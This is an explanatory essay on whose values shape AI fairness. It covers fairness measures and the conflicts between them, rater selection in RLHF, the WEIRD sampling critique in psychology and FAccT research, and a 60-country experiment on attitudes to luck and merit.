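# Whose Values Count in AI Fairness: Western Samples, Non-Western Ideas of Justice and Diverse Datasets

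## What is a fairness measure, and where do values enter it?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) fairness study whether automated systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job, bail or medical care treat people justly. Their main tools are fairness measures, which are formulas that compare how a system treats different groups, such as men and women or members of different castes. Most of these formulas draw on Western law and philosophy, and some researchers doubt that they suit the rest of the world. There is a similar doubt about language models, the systems behind chatbots, because companies train them partly on people's judgements about which answers are good, and far more of those people come from some places than from others.

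### How a system learns from examples

A bank might want to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Each of its records of past borrowers pairs a set of features (income, debts, years in the same job) with a label (repaid or defaulted). A learning program adjusts the many numbers in a formula, called a model, until the model's predictions for those borrowers come close to the labels. The bank then tests the model on records it held back, to see whether the predictions are accurate for those too. For a new applicant, the model produces a score, say 0.7, that estimates the chance of repayment, and the bank lends to everyone whose score is above a cut-off.

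Deleting race or gender from the records leaves other features that act as proxies, meaning that they indirectly reveal group membership. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, a lender's model has no information on race but learns that ZIP codes predict repayment. Because housing is segregated, the lender rejects a disproportionate number of Black applicants. Auditors therefore compare the decisions themselves across groups.

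### Three common measures

Write D = 1 for an approved loan, Y = 1 for a person who would repay, R for the score and G for the group. Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The vertical bar reads "given", so the left side is the probability of approval for a member of group A.

Equal opportunity looks only at people who merit the favourable decision and requires that each group's deserving members receive it at the same rate. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced it with the case of lending, where the deserving are those who pay the money back:

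P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

This places no condition on applicants who would default. Equalized odds, a stricter measure from the same paper, also requires the rate at which the lender wrongly approves these applicants to match across groups.

Calibration concerns the scores. Of all the people with a score of 0.7, 70 in 100 should repay, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B) = r

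For a system that outputs only yes or no, the nearest counterpart is predictive parity, which requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in every group. Researchers have proposed many more formulas, but a review, *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), lists demographic parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity as the most widely used.

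### A lender with 90 loans

A lender has 90 loans to give and 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Sixty applicants in A would repay, as would 30 in B. To keep the example simple, the lender knows which applicants would repay.

| | Lend to the 90 who would repay | Lend to 45 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in A and B | 60% and 30% | 45% and 45% |
| Creditworthy applicants approved in A and B | 100% and 100% | 75% and 100% |
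| Creditworthy applicants refused | 0 | 15, all in A |
| Loans that default | 0 | 15, all in B |

Lending to exactly the 90 creditworthy applicants satisfies equal opportunity and gives group A twice as many loans as group B. Splitting the loans evenly between the groups satisfies demographic parity, but 15 creditworthy people in A are refused loans and 15 borrowers in B default.

Hardt and colleagues would favor equal opportunity here. They object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ between groups, as they do in the table. They add that a lender can meet the parity test by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each, and that this can happen without malice when the lender has little data on one group.

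A supporter of the even split will ask why only 30 people in B would repay. If past discrimination left B with less income and wealth, a bank that lends strictly by expected repayment carries that injustice into credit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hellman holds that this "compounding" of injustice gives the bank a moral reason not to lend this way, though other reasons can outweigh it. But defaulting also harms the borrower, and the 15 people who default are all in B. We can calculate the size of each loss, but not which policy is fairer, because that depends on how much a refusal in A matters compared with a default in B, and on whether B's history matters at all.

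Real lenders cannot predict perfectly who will repay, which creates a further conflict. Suppose that in both groups the model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so equalized odds holds. The lender makes 48 good loans and 8 bad ones in A, and 24 good and 14 bad in B. Predictive parity fails because 86% of approved applicants from A repay, but only 63% of those from B. The lender could raise the approval threshold for B until those percentages match, but it would then refuse more of B's creditworthy applicants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a general result of this kind in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). When prediction is imperfect and groups differ in their base rate (here, the share who would repay), calibrated scores cannot also give people with the same outcome the same average score in each group.

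The proof was relevant to an existing dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many American states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Its defenders pointed to predictive parity, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both sides' statistics were correct. Green and Hu, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, object to calling this an impossibility of fairness. They argue that the mathematics shows only that two statistics conflict, and that a further argument is needed to show that either one amounts to fairness.

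### Where values enter

People have to make at least six choices that the data cannot determine: which groups to compare, which measure to apply, what counts as merit, who labels the data, whose feedback trains a language model, and who may contest the result.

The formulas do not specify which groups to compare. An auditor in the United States will usually choose race and sex, and an Indian auditor who copied that list would miss caste. Checking every possible group does not solve the problem, because, as Hu argues, a score that is calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, will be miscalibrated for some other grouping unless it is perfectly accurate. An auditor therefore has to decide which failures matter, and philosophers disagree about how. Hedden reasons about fairness with invented groups, such as people who happen to be in room A or room B, while Lazar and Stone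 hold that a model's poorer performance for a group matters more when it results from injustice. What defines a group is also open to dispute. If a bank refuses a Black applicant because of low income and accepts a richer white applicant, the two cases look different, unless having a low income is part of what it is to be Black in that society.

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) says the choice of measure is often left to the system's designer. *I think this is fair* (2025) reports that specialists sometimes take a measure from their organisation's standard set or reuse one from an earlier evaluation. Nearly half of the existing studies on reducing unfairness rely on a single measure. Choosing a measure out of habit hides a moral decision, so *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) offers a framework for spelling out the assumptions behind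 each formula. A measure also need not require equality. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) mentions two alternatives from philosophy: John Rawls's maximin rule, which judges an arrangement by how the worst-off group fares, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for disadvantaged people. A lender who followed maximin would accept unequal approval rates if they left the poorer group better off. The harm of an error also depends on how the prediction is used. A false prediction that someone will reoffend does them a grave wrong if it keeps them in jail, but may benefit them if it gets them a place in a support programme.

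In the loan example, merit meant repayment, which a bank can observe. Merit is harder to observe in other cases. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its records show who was arrested, and police arrest more people where they patrol more. An employer wants reliable staff and relies on references from former bosses, some of whom may judge a woman's absences more harshly than a man's. Equal opportunity takes such labels as given, so a hiring model could meet the formula exactly and still pass on the prejudice of the bosses who decided who counted as deserving. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their test uses only the joint statistics of group, decision and outcome, and they prove that no such test can distinguish situations with the same statistics but different causes, even where people's intuitions about fairness would differ.

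Many labels are opinions. Whether an online comment is toxic depends on whom you ask, so a developer who pays raters (people who label data or judge a model's answers) must decide what to do when they disagree. One option is to take the majority view. In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed another, called "jury learning", in which the developer states openly which groups of raters should decide a case and in what proportions.

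Language models depend on raters in a different way. Developers first train a model to predict text, then commonly adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, raters rank several possible answers. Second, the developer combines the rankings if more than one person judged the same answer. Third, the developer uses the results to build a reward model, a second program that scores any answer. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

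The group of raters can be small. For InstructGPT, an early model of this type, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that in most cases only one contractor judged each comparison. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases, and they stated that they were not claiming that they, the contractors or the company's customers were the right people to ask. A company's choice of which raters to keep can also change the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues studied two sets of ratings and found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

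Some of this work has since moved from raters to written documents. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, a long statement of the values the company wants the model to have. Claude itself uses the document to rank possible responses, and the company can train later versions on those rankings. Anthropic took advice from outside experts, but its staff decided what the document contains, so here the values enter mainly through the drafting.

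One of the 15 creditworthy people in group A whom the even split turns away might want to know why, and group statistics would not explain the decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy", since people need to know how a decision was made in order to correct errors, and how future decisions will be made in order to plan. Others add that some decisions are legitimate only if the person affected has had a hearing. A society has to decide who has such a right, which decisions it covers, and whether people can object to the definition of merit or only to mistakes in their file.

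### Three claims and the evidence each needs

*The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) uses the label WEIRD for people from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies. Most participants in behavioural research come from these societies.

People arguing about WEIRD samples and AI tend to conflate three claims. The psychological claim is that people in different societies judge fairness differently. The statistical claim is that research and data over-represent some people. The ethical claim is that the values of everyone else ought to count.

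To test the psychological claim, researchers have to give the same task to similar samples in more than one society and check that the task means the same thing in each. A study within one country, however large, can neither support nor refute the claim.

Checking the counting claim requires only a tally and a population to compare it with. The choice of population matters because a pool of raters can match a company's customers but be very different from the people its system affects. Even a representative sample may include too few members of a minority for a model to work well for them. If a minority makes up 2% of a country, a representative sample of 1,000 contains only 20 of its members.

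Neither claim implies the other. Henrich and colleagues point out that it would be reasonable to generalize from narrow samples in any area where good evidence showed that people vary little. They therefore reviewed comparative experiments and found substantial variation, with WEIRD participants frequently at the extremes. Yet they expect people everywhere to share a great deal. They object that psychologists who study so few populations cannot tell what is shared from what varies.

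No experiment or tally can establish the ethical claim. If a survey found that most people in a country wanted lenders to split loans evenly between groups, that would be a fact about opinion. Deciding whether lenders there should do so would take a further argument. The need for that argument would be even clearer if most people instead wanted to deny group B loans altogether.

Coyne shows how much that further argument matters when choosing raters. If raters stand in for a company's designers, they do not need to be representative, because their job is to guess what the designers would say. If they provide evidence, the right selection depends on what the evidence is about. Learning what a community thinks usually takes a proportional sample, while learning what harms people takes a wide range of people, because outsiders often fail to foresee how something will hurt. If raters have authority,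 so that their verdict binds the company even when it disagrees, they need to be a random or representative selection of the public, and the company probably has to consent to being bound.

In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the company's written rules. Where the two differed, researchers proposed changes to the rules. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion, but OpenAI kept the authority to change the rules.

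## How narrow are the samples behind psychology and AI fairness research, and when does it matter?

Henrich and colleagues claimed that WEIRD participants dominate behavioural research and are often outliers. A blog review from the same year, Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010), called the second claim the more controversial.

### What the 96% figure counts

Writers on this subject often say that 96% of psychology's samples come from countries with 12% of the world's people. Both numbers go back to the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett, whose *The neglected 95%* (2008) covered six journals of the American Psychological Association, each the leading journal in its branch of psychology. According to *The Neglected 95% Revisited* (Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett, 2020), Arnett recorded the country of each sample in the articles those journals published from 2003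 to 2007. Americans supplied 68% of the samples, and Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Western Europe brought the total to 96%.

The 96% is a share of samples in six American journals, so an experiment on 40 students counts as much as a survey of 5,000 adults. It excludes research in Brazilian or Indian journals, even though Americans now make up at most about a quarter of the world's psychologists. Researchers who cite the figure also tend to broaden it. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), for example, describe it in *WEIRD ICWSM* as the share of research participants in psychology.

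Thalmayer and colleagues repeated the count for 2014 to 2018, using 3,447 articles from the same six journals. The American share had fallen to 62%, but European samples made up most of the difference. The United States, the other English-speaking countries and Europe together still supplied 93%. Asia supplied 4%, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East each supplied 1% or less. The team counted each country once per article, so an article with six American studies and one from another country added one sample for each country. When they counted every sample separately, the American share in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* rose from 60% to 74%.

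That journal did come to rely less on undergraduates, who fell from 67% of its American samples to 39% over the decade. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, largely replaced them. These workers are younger, more educated and more liberal than Americans in general.

The newest count, *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026), examined 661 quantitative articles that five British Psychological Society journals published from 2021 to 2023. Of the 1,293 samples in those articles, 67.6% were Western, 9.9% Asian and 1.2% African. The articles gave no country for 13.1% of the samples, and without those the Western share is about 78%. Both figures are below the earlier 93%, but the two counts cannot show a trend because they cover different journals and Petrutiu and colleagues place Eastern Europe outside the West.

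Meta-analyses combine the results of earlier studies, so they have the same imbalance. Górski (2026), in *The Weird Essence. Evidence of Cultural Bias In Psychological Meta-Analyses*, examined 322 meta-analyses published in one leading journal between 1988 and 2023 and found that 92% of their samples came from WEIRD countries.

### The count for AI fairness

The leading conference on AI fairness is FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) collected the 416 papers FAccT published from 2018 to 2022. Only 128 used data about people whose number and country the researchers could establish. Of those 128, 84% used only Western participants and 63% only Americans. Nine papers, or 7%, used only non-Western participants.

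Ninety of the 128 papers relied entirely on existing datasets, so many of the people counted as "participants" are defendants or borrowers who are included because a court or bank kept records on them.

To compare countries of different sizes, Septiandri and colleagues calculate a ratio:

papers ratio = (country's share of papers) ÷ (country's share of world population)

A ratio of 1 means that a country's share of entries equals its share of the world's population. A paper with participants from several countries counts as one entry for each country, which gives 228 entries in total. Americans account for 106 of these, or 46.5%, but make up about 4.3% of the world's population, so their ratio is 10.85. India, with eight papers, has a ratio of 0.20. The ratio means little for very small countries, since a single paper gives Iceland a ratio of 94.

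Reused datasets inflate these results, most obviously the number of participants. Septiandri and colleagues multiplied each dataset's size by the number of papers that used it, so a file of 1,000 German borrowers that appears in 13 papers became 13,000 participants. Counting large American surveys the same way produced 16.6 million Americans, or 93.6% of all participants. They chose this method to show how heavily the field relies on a few datasets, but 93.6% is not the share of distinct people.

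The 84% is a share of papers, so it is affected by how often a dataset is reused but not by how large the dataset is. Twenty-one papers used the records of American defendants scored by COMPAS, the reoffending tool at the centre of the ProPublica dispute, and each counts as another Western paper. Reuse may not explain much of the imbalance, however. Papers whose authors collected their own data were slightly less Western, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 35 such papers, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

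Two related conferences offer a comparison. CHI is the main conference on how people use computers, and ICWSM publishes research on social media.

| Conference | Years | Papers collected | Papers analysed | Only Western participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHI | 2016–2020 | 3,269 | 1,076 | 76% |
| FAccT | 2018–2022 | 416 | 128 | 84% |
| ICWSM | 2018–2022 | 494 | 420 | 37% |

In 2021, Linxen and colleagues found that 73% of the samples in CHI papers were Western, and this is the figure usually cited. Septiandri and colleagues recalculated it by paper and got 76%.

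ICWSM's 37% depends partly on an assumption about where users live. Many of its papers analyse posts from a platform without stating the users' locations. For those papers, Septiandri and colleagues used the platform's usage rates by country. Twitter posts from unknown places therefore count as partly Japanese and partly Mexican, even if Americans wrote nearly all of them. The researchers acknowledge that the results look more Western without this step. Social media data probably come from more places than court records do, but the gap between 37% and 84% exaggerates the difference.

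All three counts end before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they describe the field before chatbots became one of its main subjects.

### Are Western participants unusual?

Henrich and colleagues based their argument on several comparisons. Americans differed from other Westerners, Westerners from people in other industrial societies, and American students from other American adults. The evidence included economic games and tests of reasoning, but the best-known evidence came from an optical illusion.

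In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in short fins. The line whose fins open outwards looks longer than the line whose fins fold back over it. In the 1960s Marshall Segall's team showed versions of it to nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies. Students in Evanston, Illinois, saw a strong illusion, while San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa seemed barely to see it. Segall's team suggested that people who grow up among right-angled buildings learn to read the fins as the corners of rooms and boxes. Henrich and colleagues adopted this explanation and called the illusion a by-product of culture. They reasoned that if something as basic as vision could vary between societies, psychologists could not safely assume that anything else was universal.

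Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the cultural explanation is "almost certainly false". They offer five lines of evidence:

1. Other animals are susceptible. Researchers trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food, and the fish then chose the line that looks longer to people. The guppies had grown up in a tank of gravel and plants. Pigeons, parakeets and lizards show the effect too, although a study of dogs did not find it.
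2. Natural landscapes contain the pattern that supposedly comes from buildings. Howe and Purves used a laser scanner to measure scenes of grass, trees and slopes. Shapes that matched the longer-looking figure tended to come from physically longer things, and scenes with buildings showed the pattern no more strongly.
3. The illusion does not need straight lines or corners. It works with semicircles in place of the fins, and even with nothing but dots.
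4. People can feel it. When blindfolded volunteers traced raised versions of the figure, one line had to be about 30% longer than the other before the two felt equal. The figure for sight was 28%.
5. It does not require visual experience. Nine children in north India, blind from birth with dense cataracts, all saw the illusion within hours of seeing clearly for the first time.

In 2022, Joseph Henrich and co-authors had already criticised the study of the nine children for its tiny sample, its crude measure and its lack of information about how much the children had seen when they were younger. Amir and Firestone reply that if the nine children had been guessing, there would have been only a 1 in 512 chance of them all choosing the expected line. They add that people blind from birth feel the touch version at least as strongly as sighted people do.

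The 1960s data also have problems. Segall's team discarded participants whose answers looked confused or biased, which removed more than half of some groups. With everyone included, the Zulu sample moved closer to the Western ones. South African gold miners, who worked in a man-made environment, were among the least susceptible groups, which the theory did not predict. One experimenter admitted to an impulse to correct unexpected answers, and several worried about what their interpreters had told participants. Other researchers found contrary patterns, including W. H. R. Rivers, who in 1905 reported a stronger illusion among the Urali and Sholaga, forest peoples of India, than among the English. Using economic games as their example, Baumard and Sperber (2010) warn more broadly in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?* that apparent differences in psychology may come from different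 understandings of what the experiment is about.

The five lines of evidence are strong against the claim that culture creates the illusion, but weaker against the claim that surroundings alter its strength, because studying guppies can't show how much people differ from one another. For that we need comparisons between societies, and the old comparisons are poor.

Newer comparisons from Namibia do show large differences, though mostly on other images. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* tests the Coffer illusion, a pattern of lines in which a viewer can find either rectangles or circles. Among British and American participants, 97% saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba participants from traditional villages saw only circles or saw them first. According to blue News (2025), 48% of the villagers saw only circles. About half therefore saw both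 shapes, so the experiment may reveal more about what people notice first than about what their eyes can detect.

That explanation fits less well with some of the team's other results. In *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, rural Namibians often failed to see effects that were obvious to British and American participants, and the reverse also happened. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* also compares people from a Namibian town and concludes, against Amir and Firestone, that culture shapes several aspects of vision once assumed to be universal. The cause remains unclear. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* notes that tracing the Coffer result to the shape of people's houses would take more research. Villages and cities also differ in schooling and familiarity with printed pictures.

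The most famous example used to support the outlier thesis is therefore now a bad one, but this does not refute the thesis. Even Amir and Firestone accept that psychology relies too heavily on affluent Western samples, and they consider it beyond dispute that culture influences political views and religious commitments.

### How often do findings vary, and between whom?

We cannot learn how common such differences are from examples chosen because they are striking. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project by Richard Klein and colleagues, came closer to a general test by repeating 28 published experiments with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. About half of the original findings held up. Results for most of the 28 experiments varied little from sample to sample, and an effect that failed overall usually failed everywhere. Eleven did vary clearly, and most of these were among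 the larger effects. The team found little difference between more WEIRD and less WEIRD samples.

This is good evidence against assuming that every psychological result differs between countries, but weaker evidence that culture seldom matters. Robin Schimmelpfennig and colleagues objected in 2024 that the samples covered little cultural variety and that the comparison had low statistical power, so it could easily miss real differences. They also reanalysed the data with other measures of culture, and their conclusions did not change substantially. Many participants were university students, who may resemble students abroad more than they resemble farmers in their own country.

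How different two societies are is itself something researchers can measure. In 2020 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues proposed a scale of cultural distance based on the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions about values to national samples in many countries. They borrowed a statistic from population genetics, the fixation index, and treated answers to survey questions as geneticists treat variants of a gene:

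F = (H_total − H_within) ÷ H_total

H is the chance that two people picked at random give different answers. H_total is that chance when the two countries are pooled, and H_within is the average of the chances in each country. Suppose 80% of people in one country answer yes to a question and 40% do in another of equal size. The chance of different answers is 0.32 in the first country and 0.48 in the second, an average of 0.40. In the pooled population, 60% answer yes and the chance is 0.48. F is therefore (0.48 − 0.40) ÷ 0.48, or about 0.17. F would be 0 if both countries had the same mix of answers, and 1 if everyone in one said yes and everyone in the other said no.

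Combining this over many questions gives a graded distance between any two countries, with Canada close to the United States and Egypt far from it. The team found that distance predicted various psychological differences, and that regions within the United States were relatively alike. Researchers can use the scale to choose a second country different enough to be a demanding test of a finding. But the scale only measures differences in answers to this survey, and two countries that are far apart on religion can still agree about how to divide money.

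### What the WEIRD label hides

A graded measure also avoids a common complaint about the WEIRD label. According to *WEIRD*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of research terms, critics object that the label splits the world in two and erases variation between and within societies. The five traits also don't always occur together. Japan and South Korea are educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, yet Septiandri and colleagues classify them as non-Western.

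Countries like these dominate the research that is meant to correct the imbalance. *WEIRD-Confucian Comparisons*, an analysis of 1,466,019 scientific abstracts, reports that researchers tend to compare Western societies with Confucian East Asia and then draw conclusions about "non-WEIRD" cultures in general. The Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks larger or smaller depending on the size of the circles around it, shows why this is risky. Scientific American describes a study that found no strong difference in the illusion between people in the United States and China. But *Effects of Culture and the Urban Environment* reports that Himba children in remote villages showed no illusion until the age of nine or ten, and that children in the nearest Namibian town showed a stronger illusion than the village children. A study of only Americans and Chinese people would have missed this variation,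 and the label "non-WEIRD" makes it easy to overlook because it puts Chinese students and Himba herders in one category.

The label also makes it easy to overlook which groups within Western countries are missing from samples. Thalmayer and colleagues found that the share of American studies with mainly ethnic-minority participants fell from 23% in 2007 to 15% in 2014–2018. A journal could replace half of its American samples with Danish and Dutch ones and look more international without including anyone from a poor community.

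*Psychology's WEIRD Problems* (Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs, 2023) argues that the original criticism was too narrow because psychology's theories, methods and institutions are also WEIRD, and that this helps explain why calls for broader samples have achieved so little. Editorial boards have changed less than participant samples. In 2018, 82% of editorial board members at the six American journals worked in the United States, the same share as ten years earlier.

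This objection matters for AI fairness because researchers can still ask a broad sample a narrow question. They could ask people in 40 countries whether a lender should equalize approval rates or treat creditworthy applicants alike, but nobody could reply that the lender should forgive old debts or that a village council should decide.

### When a narrow sample is likely to mislead

Replication Index's *It is OK to be a WEIRD science*, an essay on psychological methods, defends narrow samples as long as researchers name the population they studied and claim nothing about anyone else. A Canadian clinic, for instance, can reasonably ask whether a therapy helps Canadians. The essay uses the example of mindfulness therapy, for which pooled trials from many countries showed a moderate average benefit. The strongest evidence came mostly from Iran and China, and the Western results were weaker,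 so the average fit neither group. Differences in how researchers ran the trials may explain the regional gap, but a Canadian patient would have reason to doubt the average either way.

A narrow sample is likely to mislead when the claim covers people outside it and the result depends on something those people may not share. Checking for this means stating whom the claim is about, working out what the result depends on, and looking for a test among people who differ in that respect. If nobody has run one, the claim should cover only the population sampled. How basic a process seems is an unreliable guide to whether everyone shares it, as the Ebbinghaus results from Namibia show.

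In AI fairness research, the rule gives different answers for different kinds of results. The proof that calibration conflicts with equal average scores holds in every country, because it doesn't depend on a sample. A method that narrows the gap in error rates between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data has worked for defendants from one county in Florida. It may fail in an Indian court, where base rates, police records and the relevant groups are different, and only Indian data can show whether it does. The rule applies most strictly to studies of which decisions people consider fair, because their results depend on the participants' values.

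## Do people in different societies judge fairness differently?

Poll answers about whether inequality is fair are hard to compare between countries such as Norway and Kenya, because each person pictures the salaries, taxes and rich families of their own country. Economists avoid this problem by giving everyone the same small decision about real money. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) did this with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version in September 2026.

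### One decision in 60 countries

Two workers from an online labour marketplace did the same job. One then had a $6 bonus and the other had nothing. A third person, the spectator, had no money at stake and decided whether to move some of the bonus to the other worker. Each decision determined what a real pair of workers was paid.

The polling company Gallup put the question to spectators in 2018. Draft slides on the study by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) list representative samples of at least 1,000 people per country, with more than 3,600 in China and 3,000 in India. All the workers came from the same marketplace, whatever the spectator's country, and the researchers adjusted the amounts for local prices. They randomly assigned each spectator to one of three conditions:

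| Condition | Why one worker had the $6 | What the spectator could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | A lottery | $6 and $0, $4.50 and $1.50, or $3 and $3 |
| Merit | Better performance on the job | The same |
| Cost | A lottery | $6 and $0, $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 and $2 |

In the cost condition, half of any money that the spectator moved disappeared. If the workers end up with x and y, the inequality the spectator has chosen is

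e = |x − y| ÷ (x + y)

This equals 1 if one worker keeps everything, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 for an equal split. For two people, it is the same as the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of a country's income inequality.

The researchers wanted to know how many people hold each of three views. Egalitarians think the gap is unfair whether it comes from luck or performance. Meritocrats accept a gap that comes from performance but not one that comes from luck. Libertarians accept both. *Merit or luck?* (Mercer, 2026) notes that these names describe patterns of choices in the experiment, not complete political identities.

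Each spectator made only one decision, so nobody's view is directly visible. A person who leaves the money alone in the merit condition could be a meritocrat or a libertarian. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, explain how to estimate the shares by comparing separate groups:

libertarians = share who accept inequality in the luck condition

egalitarians = share who divide equally in the merit condition

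meritocrats = share who accept inequality in the merit condition − share who accept it in the luck condition

Suppose that 30 out of 100 people leave the money alone in the luck condition, 70 out of 100 different people do so in the merit condition, and everyone else splits it equally. The country then has 30% libertarians, 30% egalitarians and 40% meritocrats (70 minus 30). The subtraction works because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. It also assumes that nobody accepts a gap caused by a lottery but cancels one caused by performance. If some people do, the method will undercount meritocrats and overcount the other two types.

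### Agreement about merit, disagreement about luck

Almost everywhere, spectators accepted more inequality when it came from performance than when it came from luck. *The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026) cites the published paper's averages of 0.366 in the luck condition and 0.678 in the merit condition, an increase of 85%. According to Mercer, accepted inequality rose by only 14% when half of the transferred money was lost. Most spectators cared much more about how the gap arose than about this kind of loss, which economists have often treated as the main argument against redistribution.

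Worldwide, an estimated 37% of people are meritocrats, 37% are libertarians and 27% are egalitarians (figures are rounded), but the shares vary widely by country. Rutar reports that meritocrats are most common in Canada (70%), Australia (68%) and Italy (65%), while libertarians are most common in China (71%), Vietnam (64%) and Uganda (63%).

The 2020 slides rank all 60 countries, so readers can see which condition separates them. The average effects in the slides differ somewhat from the published ones, so a difference of a few places in the ranking means little.

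| Country | Inequality accepted under luck (1 = least) | Inequality accepted under merit (1 = least) | Difference that merit makes (1 = largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Egypt | 5 | 23 | 7 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 11 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 60 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 59 |

When one worker had done better, American and Chinese spectators mostly let that worker keep the money, at similar rates. When a lottery decided who got the money, Americans ranked near the middle for redistribution, while Chinese spectators redistributed less than anyone else. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release from the University of Zurich, adds that majorities in both China and India opposed redistributing gains from chance. Norwegians redistributed those gains the most, but were much less keen to equalize when one worker had done better. Bertil Tungodden, who co-wrote the study, concludes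 in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that Norway is meritocratic, not egalitarian.

Tungodden also calls meritocracy a Western idea. This is accurate on average, since the view is most common in rich, individualistic democracies. According to Rutar, the share of meritocrats is about 40 percentage points higher at the individualist end of the scale than at the collectivist end. But Western and non-Western countries overlap in the rankings. Merit made a bigger difference to spectators in Egypt, Turkey and Jordan than to those in the United States, while Germany and Spain ranked in the bottom half. An auditor would therefore be wrong to assume that every non-Western public rejects the distinction between merit and luck.

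The experiment also cannot show why countries differ. People in more unequal countries, and in more unequal regions within countries, accepted more inequality. This may be because living with inequality makes people more accepting of it, or because people who accept inequality vote for governments that do not reduce it.

### Do Chinese spectators really not mind luck?

The result from China is the most striking, but it also gives the best reason to doubt the labels. The method classifies anyone who leaves a lottery winner's money alone as a libertarian, whatever their reason. Some of these people may just not want to interfere with strangers' pay.

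Belguise, Huang and Mo (2023), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, tested whether people leave unequal divisions alone because they like large gaps or because they dislike interfering. Half of the students in the study, all from elite universities in China and France, started with the usual division of 12 units of money for one worker and none for the other. The rest started with 7 and 5. Someone who likes large gaps should widen the second division, while someone who dislikes interfering should keep either one. Chinese students kept the starting division more often than French students in both versions. Among the Chinese students who changed it, the source of the inequality affected how they divided the money. When the starting division was 12 and 0, these students also gave the losing worker about as much as the French students who changed it did.

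That last comparison is weaker than it looks. Removing everyone who left the money alone also removes any true libertarians, so the remaining students would look more meritocratic in any country. The 7-and-5 version doesn't rule out the libertarian explanation either, because a libertarian would keep that division too. Belguise and colleagues have a better argument against it. They included cases with mixed signals about merit, such as a worker who won after an unequal start, and Chinese students responded to these signals as much as French students did. People who thought every outcome was fair would have had no reason to respond.

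Belguise and colleagues suggest that the reluctance reflects a lack of political agency, meaning that some people did not grow up thinking such decisions were theirs to make. Children of workers and farmers kept the starting division more often, and students whose families had closer ties to private business did not show the reluctance. But elite students are an unusual group, and nobody has shown that the explanation holds in India, Vietnam or Uganda.

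Surveys also suggest that the 71% figure is too high as an estimate of what Chinese people believe. *Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025) describes a large study in which Chinese respondents considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck. Their views of fairness resembled those of Americans, and their support for redistribution matched that of Germans. A separate report by Science Norway puts the share of Chinese libertarians at 20%, but it counts only people who think the government should not redistribute income at all. That definition excludes people who want the state to reduce inequality but would still decline to take $3 from a stranger.

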